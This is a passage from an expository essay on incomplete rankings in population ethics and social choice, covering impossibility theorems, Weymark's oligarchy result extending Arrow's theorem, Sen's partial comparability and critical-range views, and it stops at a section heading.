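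Unranked pairs may also lead to implausible comparisons between populations of the same size. Arrhenius and Stefansson raise this objection to Hájek and Rabinowicz's proposal, described in the previous section, that commensurability comes in degrees. They argue that to block one route to the Repugnant Conclusion, the proposal must give implausible weight to the badness of inequality, and must then accept that one population is not worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off.

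Gaps in a ranking can also be much wider than anyone intended. Thornley discusses views on which some number of better lives is not worse than any number of certain other good lives. He argues that, for some two kinds of life that differ only slightly, these views must accept one of two claims. The first is that a single life of the better kind is better than any number of the slightly worse kind. The second is that enough of the slightly worse lives are not worse than any given number of the better ones, yet no number of them is better than even one. Combining the total and average rankings leads to the second claim. One person at 100 is unranked against a billion people at 99, because the billion have more welfare in total but slightly less on average. Most people would say that the billion are better, but the pair stays unranked even if another billion people at 99 are added.

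Thornley argues that ranking enough good lives above any population leads to one of two problems. Either there is a sharp boundary between lives that make a population better and lives that make it worse, or for any wonderful population and any terrible one there is a third that is unranked against both. In the second case, a purgatory could be no worse than heaven and no better than hell. He finds this about as hard to accept as the corresponding result for the billion people.

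### Probabilities in place of gaps

Eckersley's second theorem concerns someone who thinks there is a correct complete ranking but is unsure which one. She gives each complete ranking a probability. The chance that a judgement such as "B is better than A+" is mistaken is the total probability of the rankings that violate it.

Suppose that n judgements form a contradictory circle, and let p be the highest chance of error among them.

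1. Set one judgement aside. The chance that at least one of the others is mistaken is at most (n − 1)p, so they are all correct with a probability of at least 1 − (n − 1)p.
2. Whenever they are all correct, transitivity makes the remaining judgement mistaken. So its own chance of error is at least 1 − (n − 1)p.
3. That chance is at most p. So p ≥ 1 − (n − 1)p, which gives p ≥ 1/n.

However she distributes the probabilities, some judgement in the circle has at least a 1/n chance of being mistaken. For A, A+ and B, this minimum is one third. She can reach it by giving equal probability to the rankings A > B > A+, A+ > A > B, and B > A+ > A, each of which violates exactly one of the three judgements.

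The small minimum for a long circle may be misleading. Thomas's reconstruction of Arrhenius's first theorem replaces Inequality Aversion and Dominance Addition with Quantity, on which, for any population at one welfare level, some larger population at the next level down is at least as good. If the levels run from 100 to 2, this takes 98 steps. Egalitarian Dominance adds one link by raising everyone from 2 to 3, and Quality closes the circle, making a hundred links. Each link could have only a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken. But 98 of them are applications of Quantity, and a general condition fails if any of its applications does. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the three conditions, so one condition must have at least a one-in-three chance of failing.

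These probabilities give more information than a gap in the ranking, because they distinguish a judgement that is almost certainly right from one that could go either way. But they do not make the conditions consistent, since they only add numbers to the previous section's interpretation of gaps as ignorance. Eckersley still regards both incomplete rankings and probabilities as suitable for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions, a proposal a later section examines.

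### Deleting completeness from a proof

We can test what giving up completeness can do about any impossibility theorem by deleting the assumption and checking whether the proof still works. If the proof fails, unranked pairs may remove the contradiction with every other condition intact. If it still works, they help only someone who is also willing to weaken another condition.

Arrhenius did this to his own work in 1999. An earlier theorem of his had assumed that any two populations differing only in size and welfare are comparable. He counted this as a drawback and proved another theorem that leaves room for incomparable populations. Egalitarian Dominance appears in it again, along with four other conditions, each of which says that something is at least as good as something else. With suitable numbers, the proof runs in a circle:

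1. Start with ten people at 100 and one at −1. This is at least as good as nine at 100 and two at 3, because a large enough loss at the top outweighs a small gain for one person whose life is slightly bad (Minimal Non-Extreme Priority).
2. That is at least as good as 1,010 people at 3, because adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones (Quality Addition).
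3. That is better than 1,010 people at 2 (Egalitarian Dominance).
4. That is at least as good as ten people at 100 and a thousand at 1, because enough gains at the bottom make up for the losses at the top (Minimal Inequality Aversion).
5. That is at least as good as ten people at 100 and one at −1, because adding good lives is at least as good as adding bad ones (Non-Sadism).

Together, the links imply that the starting population is better than itself. Transitivity is the only structural property of the ranking that the proof uses, so here too we must give up at least two links. With the total and average rankings, these are Quality Addition and Non-Sadism. The thousand extra people at 1 raise the total, but they lower the average much more than one person at −1 does. We avoid the Sadistic Conclusion that adding the person with the bad life is better, but we also lose the claim that adding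 the thousand good lives is at least as good.

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius proves a later theorem that also defines a ranking of populations as transitive "but not necessarily complete", and he even allows two lives to be incomparable in welfare. The theorem uses a condition that, unlike Quality, many people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion would still find plausible. Roughly, the condition says that adding enough lives barely worth living cannot make up for both losing excellent lives and creating horrible ones. Thomas found a mistake in the proof that has nothing to do with completeness, and his corrected version reaches a slightly weaker conclusion from the same premises about transitivity. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, explicitly requires the social ranking to be complete, and the next section examines what is left of it without that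 requirement.

Leaving pairs unranked cannot resolve every impossibility theorem, because some don't assume a ranking. Alongside theorems from population ethics, Eckersley mentions two 2017 results about the fairness of risk scores, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan and by Alexandra Chouldechova. Chouldechova's concerns tools that predict, for example, who will reoffend. Suppose that half of one group and a fifth of another go on to reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do so. Out of a thousand people in the first group, it then wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who won't reoffend, or 20 per cent. Out of a thousand in the second, it wrongly flags 40 of 800, or 5 per cent. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, these three percentages cannot all be equal across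 the groups. Kleinberg and his colleagues prove a similar conflict between scores that mean the same thing in each group and scores that are equally accurate, on average, for people with the same outcome. Both proofs are arithmetic about rates and scores, and neither assumes that the tools can be ranked. We may well decide to leave two tools unranked when each is fairer by a different measure, but the measures will still conflict.

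## Social preferences without completeness after Arrow's theorem

If the social ranking may be incomplete, a rule can meet all of Arrow's other conditions without making anyone a dictator. But it has to give at least one person a veto, and if it treats people equally, it has to give everyone a veto.

### Arrow's conditions and the one to drop

Suppose that two or more people each rank three or more options, and that the number of people is finite. Each person's ranking is complete and transitive and may contain ties. A rule takes one ranking from each person and returns a social relation, "at least as good as". In what follows, "prefers" always means a strict preference. Arrow's conditions are:

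- Unlimited domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, then x is socially better than y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x against y in the same way in two combinations of rankings, then the social comparison of x and y is also the same in both.
- Social ordering: the social relation is complete and transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself.
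- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference for any x over any y always makes x socially better than y, whatever other people think.

No rule meets all five. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, deleted the word "complete" from the fourth condition and kept the rest of it, along with the first three. He proved that exactly one group of people then has both of these powers:

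- If every member prefers x to y, then x is socially better than y.
- If any member prefers x to y, then y is not socially at least as good as x.

So when two members of the group have opposite preferences over a pair, society leaves that pair unranked. Weymark calls such a group an oligarchy, and a dictator is an oligarchy with one member.

### Why there must be an oligarchy

A group is decisive if, for every x and y, society ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y. In his proof, Weymark looks for the smallest decisive group. The version here finds it by taking the intersection of decisive groups, a method he also mentions.

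1. Decisiveness spreads from one pair to every pair. Suppose society ranks x above y when everyone in a group prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Let the members rank x above y above a third option z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. Society ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by the Pareto principle, so it ranks x above z. We never specified how the outsiders rank x against z, so by independence the group prevails on that pair whatever they think. The same kind of argument replaces x with another option, and repeating the two moves covers every pair.
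2. The overlap of two decisive groups, G and H, is decisive. Let people in both groups rank the options x-z-y, people in H alone z-y-x, and everyone else y-x-z. Everyone in G prefers x to z, and everyone in H prefers z to y, so society ranks x above z above y. But only the people in both groups prefer x to y, and everyone else prefers y to x. By step 1, the overlap is decisive. It cannot be empty, because then everyone would prefer y to x and the Pareto principle would make y better.
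3. By the Pareto principle, the whole society is decisive. Since there are finitely many groups, we can take the overlap of all the decisive ones. This overlap, O, is decisive, and every decisive group contains all its members.
4. Every member of O has a veto. Suppose a member prefers x to y but y is socially at least as good as x. Leave everyone's ranking of x against y as it is and insert a third option z. Members of O who prefer x to y put z between them, other members put z below both, and everyone outside O puts z above both. All of O prefers x to z, so x is socially better than z, and by transitivity so is y. But the only people who prefer y to z are the members of O who do not prefer x to y. If there are none, this violates the Pareto principle. If there are some, step 1 makes them a decisive group that lacks a member of O, which contradicts step 3.

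Arrow's theorem follows. If two members of O disagree about x and y, then by step 4 neither "x is at least as good as y" nor "y is at least as good as x" holds. A complete ranking requires one of these to hold, so O can have only one member, who is a dictator.

### One person against 999

Weymark next adds anonymity, the requirement that the social ranking stays the same if people swap rankings with one another. The oligarchy then cannot include one person and exclude another, so it is the whole society. He also strengthens the Pareto principle to require that x is socially at least as good as y if everyone ranks x at least as high as y, and better if someone also prefers x. The only rule that meets these conditions is the "strong Pareto rule", under which x is socially at least as good as y if and only if everyone ranks x at least as high as y. This is the set-of-rankings construction from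 the first section, with one ranking in the set for each person.

Suppose that 999 people prefer x to y and one person prefers y to x. The strong Pareto rule leaves x and y unranked, as it would if people split 500 to 500 or if 999 of them preferred y. If the one person who prefers y to x became indifferent instead, the rule would rank x above y. When no one is indifferent, the rule ranks the pair only if everyone has the same preference.

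A smaller oligarchy ranks more pairs but ignores more people. As a rough illustration, if each person chose between x and y by tossing a coin, an oligarchy of two would agree half the time, one of three a quarter of the time, and one of ten about once in 500. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading authority widely and making the social ranking as complete as possible.

The strong Pareto rule satisfies non-dictatorship as Arrow defined it, because nobody can impose a ranking on everyone else. But most people who object to a dictator would also object to a rule that lets one person block a preference shared by the other 999. Non-dictatorship excludes only the most extreme concentration of power, so satisfying it is weak evidence that a rule is fair.

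### Ties in place of gaps

Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, derived a similar oligarchy by keeping completeness and weakening transitivity. "Better than" is still transitive, but "equally good" need not be. A unique group then prevails whenever it is unanimous, and if its members disagree about a pair, society counts the pair as a tie. Gibbard wrote the paper in response to a proposal by Frederic Schick, more than forty years before he published it.

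If we add anonymity and the stronger Pareto principle, the oligarchy again includes everyone. The result is Sen's Pareto extension rule, which ranks two options as equally good whenever some people prefer one and some prefer the other. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare this rule with Weymark's in an example with three people, who rank the options x-y-z, y-x-z and x-z-y. The last column shows their own proposal, discussed below.

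| Pair | How many prefer the first option | Strong Pareto rule | Pareto extension rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2 of 3 | Unranked | Equally good | 2/3 |
| y and z | 2 of 3 | Unranked | Equally good | 2/3 |
| x and z | 3 of 3 | x is better | x is better | 1 |

Since x is better than z, y would also be better than z if x and y were equally good. But the Pareto extension rule makes y and z equally good. The strong Pareto rule avoids this problem because it leaves these pairs unranked, and being unranked need not be transitive. Duddy and Piggins find Weymark's approach arguably more attractive for this reason. I agree, since a split vote is poor evidence that two options are exactly equally good.

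Giving up transitivity can have worse consequences than giving up completeness. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that if a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, some combination of individual rankings produces a social cycle through every option.

Gibbard named his oligarchy the "liberum veto", after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. Duddy and Piggins quote his opinion that it is "a terrible way to govern a large group". A few oligarchs can ignore everyone else, but if there are many, even a slight disagreement among them prevents a decision.

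A veto over the ranking gives less power by itself than the name suggests. The person who prefers y to x can prevent society from judging that x is better, but she cannot prevent anyone from choosing x, because both options are still maximal. Her veto affects what happens only if there is a further rule for unranked pairs. If y is the current law and the law stays in force unless society judges some alternative better, she can block the reform that 999 people want. If a majority vote decides between unranked options, her veto makes no difference.

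### A ranking with nothing in it

Arrow's other conditions don't allow a social ranking that is only slightly incomplete, with gaps only where opinion is closely divided. If two members of an oligarchy have exactly opposite rankings, they disagree about every pair, so society ranks nothing.

Cato (2018), in *Incomplete decision-making and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, requires only that society rank at least one pair of different options for each combination of individual rankings. He shows that this requirement, combined with transitivity, unlimited domain, independence and the weak Pareto principle, still implies dictatorship. The proof is short given Weymark's theorem. An oligarchy with two or more members could leave every pair unranked, so the oligarchy must have only one member. Any rule that meets the other four conditions therefore either has a dictator or sometimes leaves every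 pair unranked.

People's rankings may also have gaps. Someone who wants a large, cheap flat may be unable to rank 80 square metres for 100,000 euros against 50 square metres for 60,000. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, allows for such people. It calls someone a weak dictator if, whenever that person prefers x to y, the social ranking either puts x above y or leaves the two unranked. Under the strong Pareto rule, everyone is a weak dictator. The paper proves that any rule satisfying independence and the weak Pareto principle has a weak dictator if the options at the top of the social ranking, or those at the bottom, are always tied with one another.

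The veto doesn't depend on this condition on the top or bottom options. None of the four steps above assumes that individual rankings are complete, so they establish an oligarchy here too. Adding the condition gives a stronger result than the existence of a weak dictator. Two oligarchs with opposite rankings would leave every option unranked against every other, so neither the options at the top nor those at the bottom could be tied. The oligarchy therefore has only one member, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

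We might give up the Pareto principle as well as completeness. Suppose that a transitive rule with unlimited domain satisfies independence. Suppose also that, for any two options, some combination of individual rankings makes society rank the first at least as high as the second, and that at least one combination makes some option better than another. Then, when everyone prefers x to y, the rule must either always rank x above y, always rank y above x, or always leave the pair unranked. Yasusuke Murakami found the first two possibilities in 1968 for complete social rankings, and only incomplete rankings allow the third. For example, society might follow Bob's preference whenever Ann is indifferent and leave the pair unranked in all other cases, even when Ann and Bob both prefer x. This rule is transitive. If we also require society to rank at least one pair whatever the individual rankings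 are, somebody is either a dictator or a person whose preferences society always reverses.

### Degrees of social preference

The strong Pareto rule treats a 999-to-1 split just like an even one. Duddy and Piggins instead allow the claim that x is socially better than y to be true to a degree from 0 to 1. On their proportional rule, this degree is roughly the share of people who prefer x, so when 999 of 1,000 people prefer x to y, it is 0.999 true that x is better. Under the strong Pareto rule, the dissenter could reduce the degree to 0, but here she can only keep it below 1. Duddy and Piggins call this a weak veto and think fairness may even require that everyone have one.

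Whether weak vetoes are possible depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees. Suppose one person ranks the options z-x-y and another y-z-x. Then x is better than y to degree one half, and y is better than z to degree one half. But both people prefer z to x, so x is better than z to degree 0. The proportional rule therefore violates transitivity if transitivity requires x to be better than z to some positive degree whenever x is better than y and y is better than z to positive degrees. Duddy and Piggins prove that, under such a requirement, the members of the oligarchy have strong vetoes again.

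A weaker requirement allows two positive degrees to combine into 0. If a share p of people prefer x to y and a share q prefer y to z, then at least p + q − 1 of them prefer x to z, because at most 1 − p disagree with the first comparison and at most 1 − q with the second. We could count a graded ranking as transitive if it always meets this bound, as rankings produced by the proportional rule do.

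The degree to which x is better than y doesn't determine when we should act as if x were better. If a degree of 0.6 is enough for us to act this way, the majority cycle from the first section returns, since each of its three comparisons has a degree of two thirds.

### When society must choose

So far, society has only had to rank options. If it has to choose, we can describe its behaviour with a choice function, which takes each menu of available options and returns one or more that society may choose.

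Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, point out that Arrow originally stated independence in terms of choices. What society chooses from a menu may depend only on how people rank the options on that menu. This condition is weak by itself. Suppose two people rank three options x-y-z, two rank them z-x-y and three rank them y-z-x. The Borda count gives each option two points for every first place and one for every second, so y wins with 8 points against 7 for z and 6 for x. If z is unavailable, x beats y by four votes to three. The method uses no information about unavailable options, has no dictator, and always returns a winner.

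However, y wins from the full menu but loses to x in a smaller one. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option choosable from a menu also be choosable from any smaller menu that contains it. In *Impossibility Theorems without Collective Rationality* (1976), Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Kotaro Suzumura dropped the assumption that society's choices come from a ranking, and found that consistency conditions on the choices themselves can bring back the impossibility results. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Sen similarly observed that contraction consistency can replace the transitivity of social preference in Arrow's theorem.

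Contraction consistency has this effect because it rules out cycles. Suppose society chooses only A from the pair A and B, only B from B and C, and only C from C and A. Whichever option it chooses from all three, it rejects that option in one of the pairs, so contraction consistency fails. The same holds for longer cycles. A theorem about social preferences without cycles therefore also applies to choice functions that are not derived from a social preference.

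An example with four people and four options shows how vetoes return. Suppose the people rank the options A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A, C-D-A-B and D-A-B-C. Three people prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. If any three people could always overrule the fourth, every option would lose to another, and society would have nothing left to choose. To avoid this, at least one person must be able to block the other three on some pair. If the rule treats all options alike, and extra support never harms an option, that person can block the others on every pair. The argument works for any number of people, as long as there are at least as many options as people.

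*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) lists several theorems of this kind and concludes that weakening the consistency conditions offers "little relief". One of the theorems, by Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein, applies to any society of at least four people, even when there are fewer options than people, but it assumes that one person's change of mind is enough to break a tie.

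Without that assumption, a large society choosing from a short menu can avoid giving anyone a veto. Suppose there are 1,000 people and five options, and society rejects an option only if more than four fifths of people prefer some other available option to it. A cycle of all five options would need more than four-fifths support for each of its five comparisons. But each person's ranking can agree with at most four of them, so the average support is at most four fifths. The same reasoning rules out shorter cycles. Society can therefore always choose something, and nobody has a veto, because an option is rejected whenever 999 people prefer another available option to it.

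This supermajority rule escapes Weymark's theorem because it isn't transitive. If 85 per cent of people prefer x to y and 85 per cent prefer y to z, as few as 70 per cent may prefer x to z. The required majority also rises with the number of options. With 1,000 options it would have to exceed 99.9 per cent, and each person would have a veto again. An election with a handful of candidates is far from this limit, but a choice among all the possible ways to divide a budget can reach it.

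Kretz and Puppe get similar numbers in a more general model, in which individuals also have choice functions and need not have rankings. They require a stronger form of independence: whether society may choose x from a menu depends only on which people would choose x from that menu. The results depend on which consistency conditions both individuals and society must meet:

- If choices must come from a preference relation without cycles, some individual is a dictator.
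- If choices must be path-independent, so that choosing in stages makes no difference, there is an oligarchy. Society may choose whatever any member of it would choose.
- If choices must meet only contraction consistency, a quota rule is possible, under which society may choose an option if enough people would. In a large society with five options in total, the quota can be at most about one fifth.

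Like the supermajority rule, the last of these rules requires more than about four fifths of the people to reject y in favour of x.

The strong Pareto rule fails Kretz and Puppe's independence condition. Suppose one person ranks three options a-b-c and another ranks them c-b-a. Neither would choose b from all three, but b is maximal because there is no option that both people prefer to it. If the second person switches to c-a-b, both prefer a to b, so b is no longer maximal, even though each person's choice from the full menu is unchanged. Kretz and Puppe therefore doubt that Pareto rules genuinely escape Arrow's theorem. I think the problem is their condition. A compromise that everyone ranks second may deserve to count as maximal, and it can't be identified from people's first choices alone.

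Another way to remove vetoes is to let the comparison of two options depend partly on other options. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) proves that a voting rule must give some voter a veto if it satisfies independence, treats candidates alike, never penalises extra support and always leaves someone undefeated. The voting method Split Cycle avoids this by satisfying only a weaker form of independence. It starts from majority votes between pairs of candidates and ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle. When 999 people prefer x to y and there is no cycle, x defeats y. In the three-voter cycle from the first section, all the majorities are equally narrow, so Split Cycle ignores them all and leaves all three candidates undefeated.

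A society could also keep an incomplete ranking and use a second rule for decisions. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers this for people who are uncertain about the probabilities of outcomes. Each person has a set of probability distributions and ranks one option above another only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. One of the paper's Pareto conditions requires society to keep a large enough set of distributions too, which may rule out every complete ranking by expected utility under a single distribution. The paper instead treats the incomplete ranking as a record of what is objectively justified and builds a complete one from it, for example by judging each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. This separates combining people's preferences from filling in the gaps in the ranking.

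### Sen's defence of partial rankings

Sen thinks a social ranking can be valuable even if it often doesn't settle what to do. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that we don't need to know what a perfectly just society would look like to recognise that slavery or a preventable famine is unjust. People who disagree about ideal institutions may still agree that ending such an injustice would be an improvement. An incomplete ranking can record this agreement, and waiting for a complete one may delay action for no good reason.

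The strong Pareto rule cannot produce the ranking Sen wants. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both rank abolition above slavery, but if a slave owner in the same society prefers slavery, the rule leaves abolition and slavery unranked. Sen relies on a ranking that survives public reasoning, so he needs grounds for excluding or outweighing the slave owner's preference.

Outweighing it requires information that Arrow excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Arrow's view that comparing different people's utility "has no meaning". Measuring how strongly each person prefers x would not help by itself. Weymark notes that his result, like Arrow's, still holds with such measurements if we cannot compare one person's utility with another's.

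In 1970, Sen developed a compromise he called partial comparability. Suppose that x would give each of 999 people one more unit of welfare than y would, and that y would give the remaining person one more unit than x would. The 999 people's units are equal, but we know only that the other person's unit is worth between a hundredth of theirs and a hundred times theirs. The gain from x is then 999 units and the gain from y is at most 100, so x is better at every exchange rate in the range. If y would instead give that person 20 more units than x would, that person's gain could be worth anything from 0.2 to 2,000 units, and the options would be unranked.

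The resulting ranking is transitive and incomplete, but no one can veto a comparison merely by disagreeing with it. A slave owner's loss of income would have to be enormous to offset what the slaves gain from freedom at even one of the exchange rates we allow. How much we can condemn using such a ranking depends on how wide a range of exchange rates we allow, and people who disagree about slavery may also disagree about that range.

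## Critical-range views in population ethics

Sen's partial comparability fixes only a range for how much one person's gain counts against another's. Critical-range views likewise fix only a range for how good a life has to be before adding it makes the world better.

### A single critical level

Suppose first that we know this number, and call it c. A life at welfare level u then adds u − c to the value of a population, and the value of the whole population X is

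V_c(X) = the sum of (u − c) over everyone in X.

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed this formula in 1984 and called c the critical level. A life at welfare zero is neutral for the person living it, no better or worse than a life without any experiences. If c is also zero, the formula ranks populations by total welfare. The table compares c = 0 with c = 5, using population A from the mere addition paradox (ten people at welfare 20).

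| Critical level | Value of A | One life at 1 adds | One life at 3 adds | One life at −2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 150 | −4 | −2 | −7 |

With c = 0, the Repugnant Conclusion follows as before: 201 lives at 1 have a value of 201 and beat A.

With c = 5, each life at 1 lowers the value of a population, so no number of them makes a population better than A. But adding four lives at 3 lowers the value by 8, while adding one life at −2 lowers it by only 7. This makes it better to add one person whose life is not worth living than four whose lives are, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. A smaller positive c has the same problem, because any life between zero and c is good for the person who lives it but lowers the value of the population, and enough such lives lower it more than any given amount of misery does. If c is negative, enough lives slightly below zero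 are better than any population of wonderful lives.

Thornley points out in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that a positive critical level also implies something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. If c = 5, A is worse than 15,001 lives at 5.01, and ten lives of torment at −100 are better than 105,001 lives at 4.99. A life at 5.01 might differ from one at 4.99 only by a sweet and a hangnail. If these lives are good, it is hard to accept that the lives of torment are better, and if they are poor, it is hard to accept that A is worse.

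### Requiring agreement across a range

John Broome objected in 1992 that any single critical level would be hard to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson replied by replacing the level with an interval, and they later worked out the theory with Walter Bossert, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, recount. On this view:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if V_c(X) ≥ V_c(Y) for every c in the interval.

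This is another incomplete ranking built from a set of complete ones, one for each critical level. If X and Y have the same number of people, subtracting c for each person lowers both totals by the same amount, so the population with more total welfare is better. If X and Y differ in size, they can never be equally good, because V_c(X) and V_c(Y) are equal for at most one value of c.

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 12. We only need to check the two ends, because the gap between two populations' values changes at a constant rate as c rises. A+ again has ten people at 20 and ten at 8, and B has twenty at 15.

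| Comparison | Values at c = 0 | Values at c = 12 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 200 and 280 | 80 and 40 | Unranked |
| A and B | 200 and 300 | 80 and 60 | Unranked |
| A+ and B | 280 and 300 | 40 and 60 | B is better |
| A and 200 lives at 1 | 200 and 200 | 80 and −2,200 | A is better |
| A and 201 lives at 1 | 200 and 201 | 80 and −2,211 | Unranked |
| Adding one life at −2 or one at 3 | −2 and 3 | −14 and −9 | The life at 3 is better |
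| Adding one life at −2 or two at 3 | −2 and 6 | −14 and −18 | Unranked |

The first three rows resolve the mere addition paradox as the total and average rankings did, by giving up both judgements that compare populations of different sizes. A is better than up to 200 lives at 1 and unranked against any larger number, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow for lives at 1. Adding one life at −2 is unranked against adding two or more at 3, so the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't follow either.

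However, the view also doesn't imply that A is better than a million lives at 1, or that adding two good lives is better than adding a bad one. Nebel calls these results the Weak Repugnant Conclusion and the Weak Sadistic Conclusion. The second seems worse, because many people could accept not knowing how A compares with a million barely good lives, but very few think it's an open question whether to add one bad life or two good ones.

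The result depends on where the interval starts and ends. If it ran from 3 to 12, lives at 1 would have negative value at every critical level, so A would be better than any number of them. But adding one life at −2 would be better than adding three at 1, so the full Sadistic Conclusion would return. If the interval started below zero, adding some lives that are bad for the people living them would not make the world worse. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, rules out starting the interval below zero and feels strong pressure to start it exactly at zero.

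The upper end of the range determines how good lives must be before a larger number of them can make up for lower quality. With a range from 0 to 12, 881 lives at 13 are better than ten at 100. Raising the upper end would block this result but leave more pairs unranked. When the lower end is zero, enough slightly bad lives are worse than a few terrible ones. For example, 100,001 lives at −0.01 are worse than ten at −100. A critical-range view that starts at zero therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but fully implies its mirror image for bad lives.

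### Lives at the edge of the interval

Many philosophers have treated two slightly different theories as one. The theory defined above, which Bossert and his co-authors call critical-band utilitarianism, requires X to have at least as high a value as Y at every critical level in the interval. When the populations differ in size, critical-range utilitarianism instead requires X to have a strictly higher value than Y at every such level. Rabinowicz and several others took this second theory to be the one that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had proposed.

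Bossert and colleagues show that the two can disagree. Take the interval from 0 to 2, with both ends included, and add a life at exactly 2:

1. The added life changes the population's value by 2 − c.
2. That is zero at c = 2 and positive at every lower critical level in the interval.
3. On the band view, the larger population is at least as good, and since the smaller one is not at least as good in return, the larger is better.
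4. On the range view, the tie at c = 2 prevents the larger population from being better, so the two are unranked.

The same thing happens in the table above, where A ties with exactly 200 lives at welfare level 1 when c = 0. A is better on the band view, but the two are unranked on a range view whose range includes zero.

On the band view, the ranking is the same whether or not the interval includes either of its ends. The range view gives that same ranking only when the interval excludes both ends, and otherwise leaves more pairs unranked. Bossert and his co-authors prefer to exclude both. They argue that if adding a person at some level is neither good nor bad, the same should be true at any level extremely close to it. This can't hold at an end that belongs to the interval, because adding a person just beyond that end is good or bad. Little in the wider debate depends on this choice. Below,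 "critical-range view" covers both theories, and calculations use the band definition.

The welfare levels at which adding a person leaves the old and new populations unranked form an unbroken interval. Suppose that adding a person at 3 or at 9 leaves the populations unranked, but that adding her at 6 makes things at least as good as before. Adding her at 9 is at least as good as adding her at 6, so by transitivity it is also at least as good as adding nobody, which contradicts the assumption. Similar reasoning about level 3 shows that adding her at 6 can't make things worse, so 6 must leave the populations unranked too.

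### The thought that adding a person is neutral

Many people have a reason to accept an interval of critical levels that is independent of its use in blocking two unwelcome conclusions. If a couple has a child whose life will go reasonably well and who affects nobody else, few of us think that they have made the world better or worse. Jan Narveson expressed this idea in 1973 by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

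In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He adds that it has limits, because creating a person whose life will be miserable is bad, and perhaps creating one whose life will be wonderful is good. Between those limits, the intuition covers a range of welfare levels rather than a single one.

Rabinowicz explains why "neutral" can't mean "equally good" if there is more than one neutral level. Suppose that adding Cain at level 4 or at level 8 would result in a world equally as good as the one without him. The two worlds with Cain would then be equally good. But the world where he is at 8 is better for him and no worse for anyone else, so it is better. Adding a person at some neutral level must therefore leave the worlds with and without that person unranked.

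### Harms and benefits that disappear

Broome finds the intuition attractive but rejects it. His most serious objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that adding a person can stop unrelated good or bad changes from making the world better or worse overall. Rabinowicz sets out the objection with four worlds, relabelled here. All the welfare levels shown are assumed to be in the neutral range.

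| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| K | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| L | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| M | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

1. K is J with Cain added at a neutral level, so J and K are unranked.
2. L is better than K, since Cain gains more than Eve loses and welfare is more equal. If J were at least as good as L, it would be better than K. So J is not at least as good as L.
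3. J is better than M, because Eve is better off and Adam is no worse off.
4. L is M with Cain added at a neutral level, so L and M are unranked. If L were at least as good as J, it would be better than M. So L is not at least as good as J.
5. J and L are therefore unranked.

Moving from J to L harms Eve and adds a neutral life. Broome thinks a bad change and a neutral change should together be bad, but here they are not. Similarly, if Eve instead goes from 1 to 2 and Cain joins at 1, the new world is not better than the old one, even though Eve benefits. The argument uses only transitivity and some modest judgements about Adam, Eve and Cain, so a different formula for the critical range would not avoid it.

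Enough added lives can offset a harm of any size. With a critical range from 0 to 12, suppose that everyone in A falls from 20 to 1, a total loss of 190 units. If we also add 32 people at 6, the result is no worse than A.

Nebel discusses an example of Broome's that shows why this matters in practice. Suppose that global warming will kill a hundred million people, reducing their lifetime welfare from 4 to 2, and will also prevent the existence of another hundred million who would have been at 4. If the second group were going to exist either way, the deaths would clearly make things worse. But with a critical range from 0 to 12, the warmer world is unranked against the cooler one, so the range view does not imply that it is worse, even though nobody benefits from the warming.

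An equivalent form of the theory suggests that greediness is hard to avoid. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, prove that any critical band is equivalent to a single critical level in the middle of the band plus a threshold that grows with the difference in population size. For the range from 0 to 12, we compute both values with c = 6, and X is at least as good as Y only if X's value exceeds Y's by at least 6 times the difference in their population sizes. A and A+ have values of 140 and 160. They differ by ten people, so the threshold is 60, and the gap of 20 is too small to rank them.

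The paper also introduces views with a constant threshold, which is the same however much the population sizes differ. These would limit the harm that added lives below the critical level could offset. But if the threshold is always 60, adding one life at −2 is better than adding 23 at 3, because their values, −8 and −69, differ by 61. Setting the critical level at zero would avoid this, but 260 lives at 1 would then be better than A. With enough lives, the difference in value can exceed any fixed threshold. To avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, the threshold therefore has to keep growing with the numbers, and enough neutral lives can then offset any amount of harm.

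### Rabinowicz's reply

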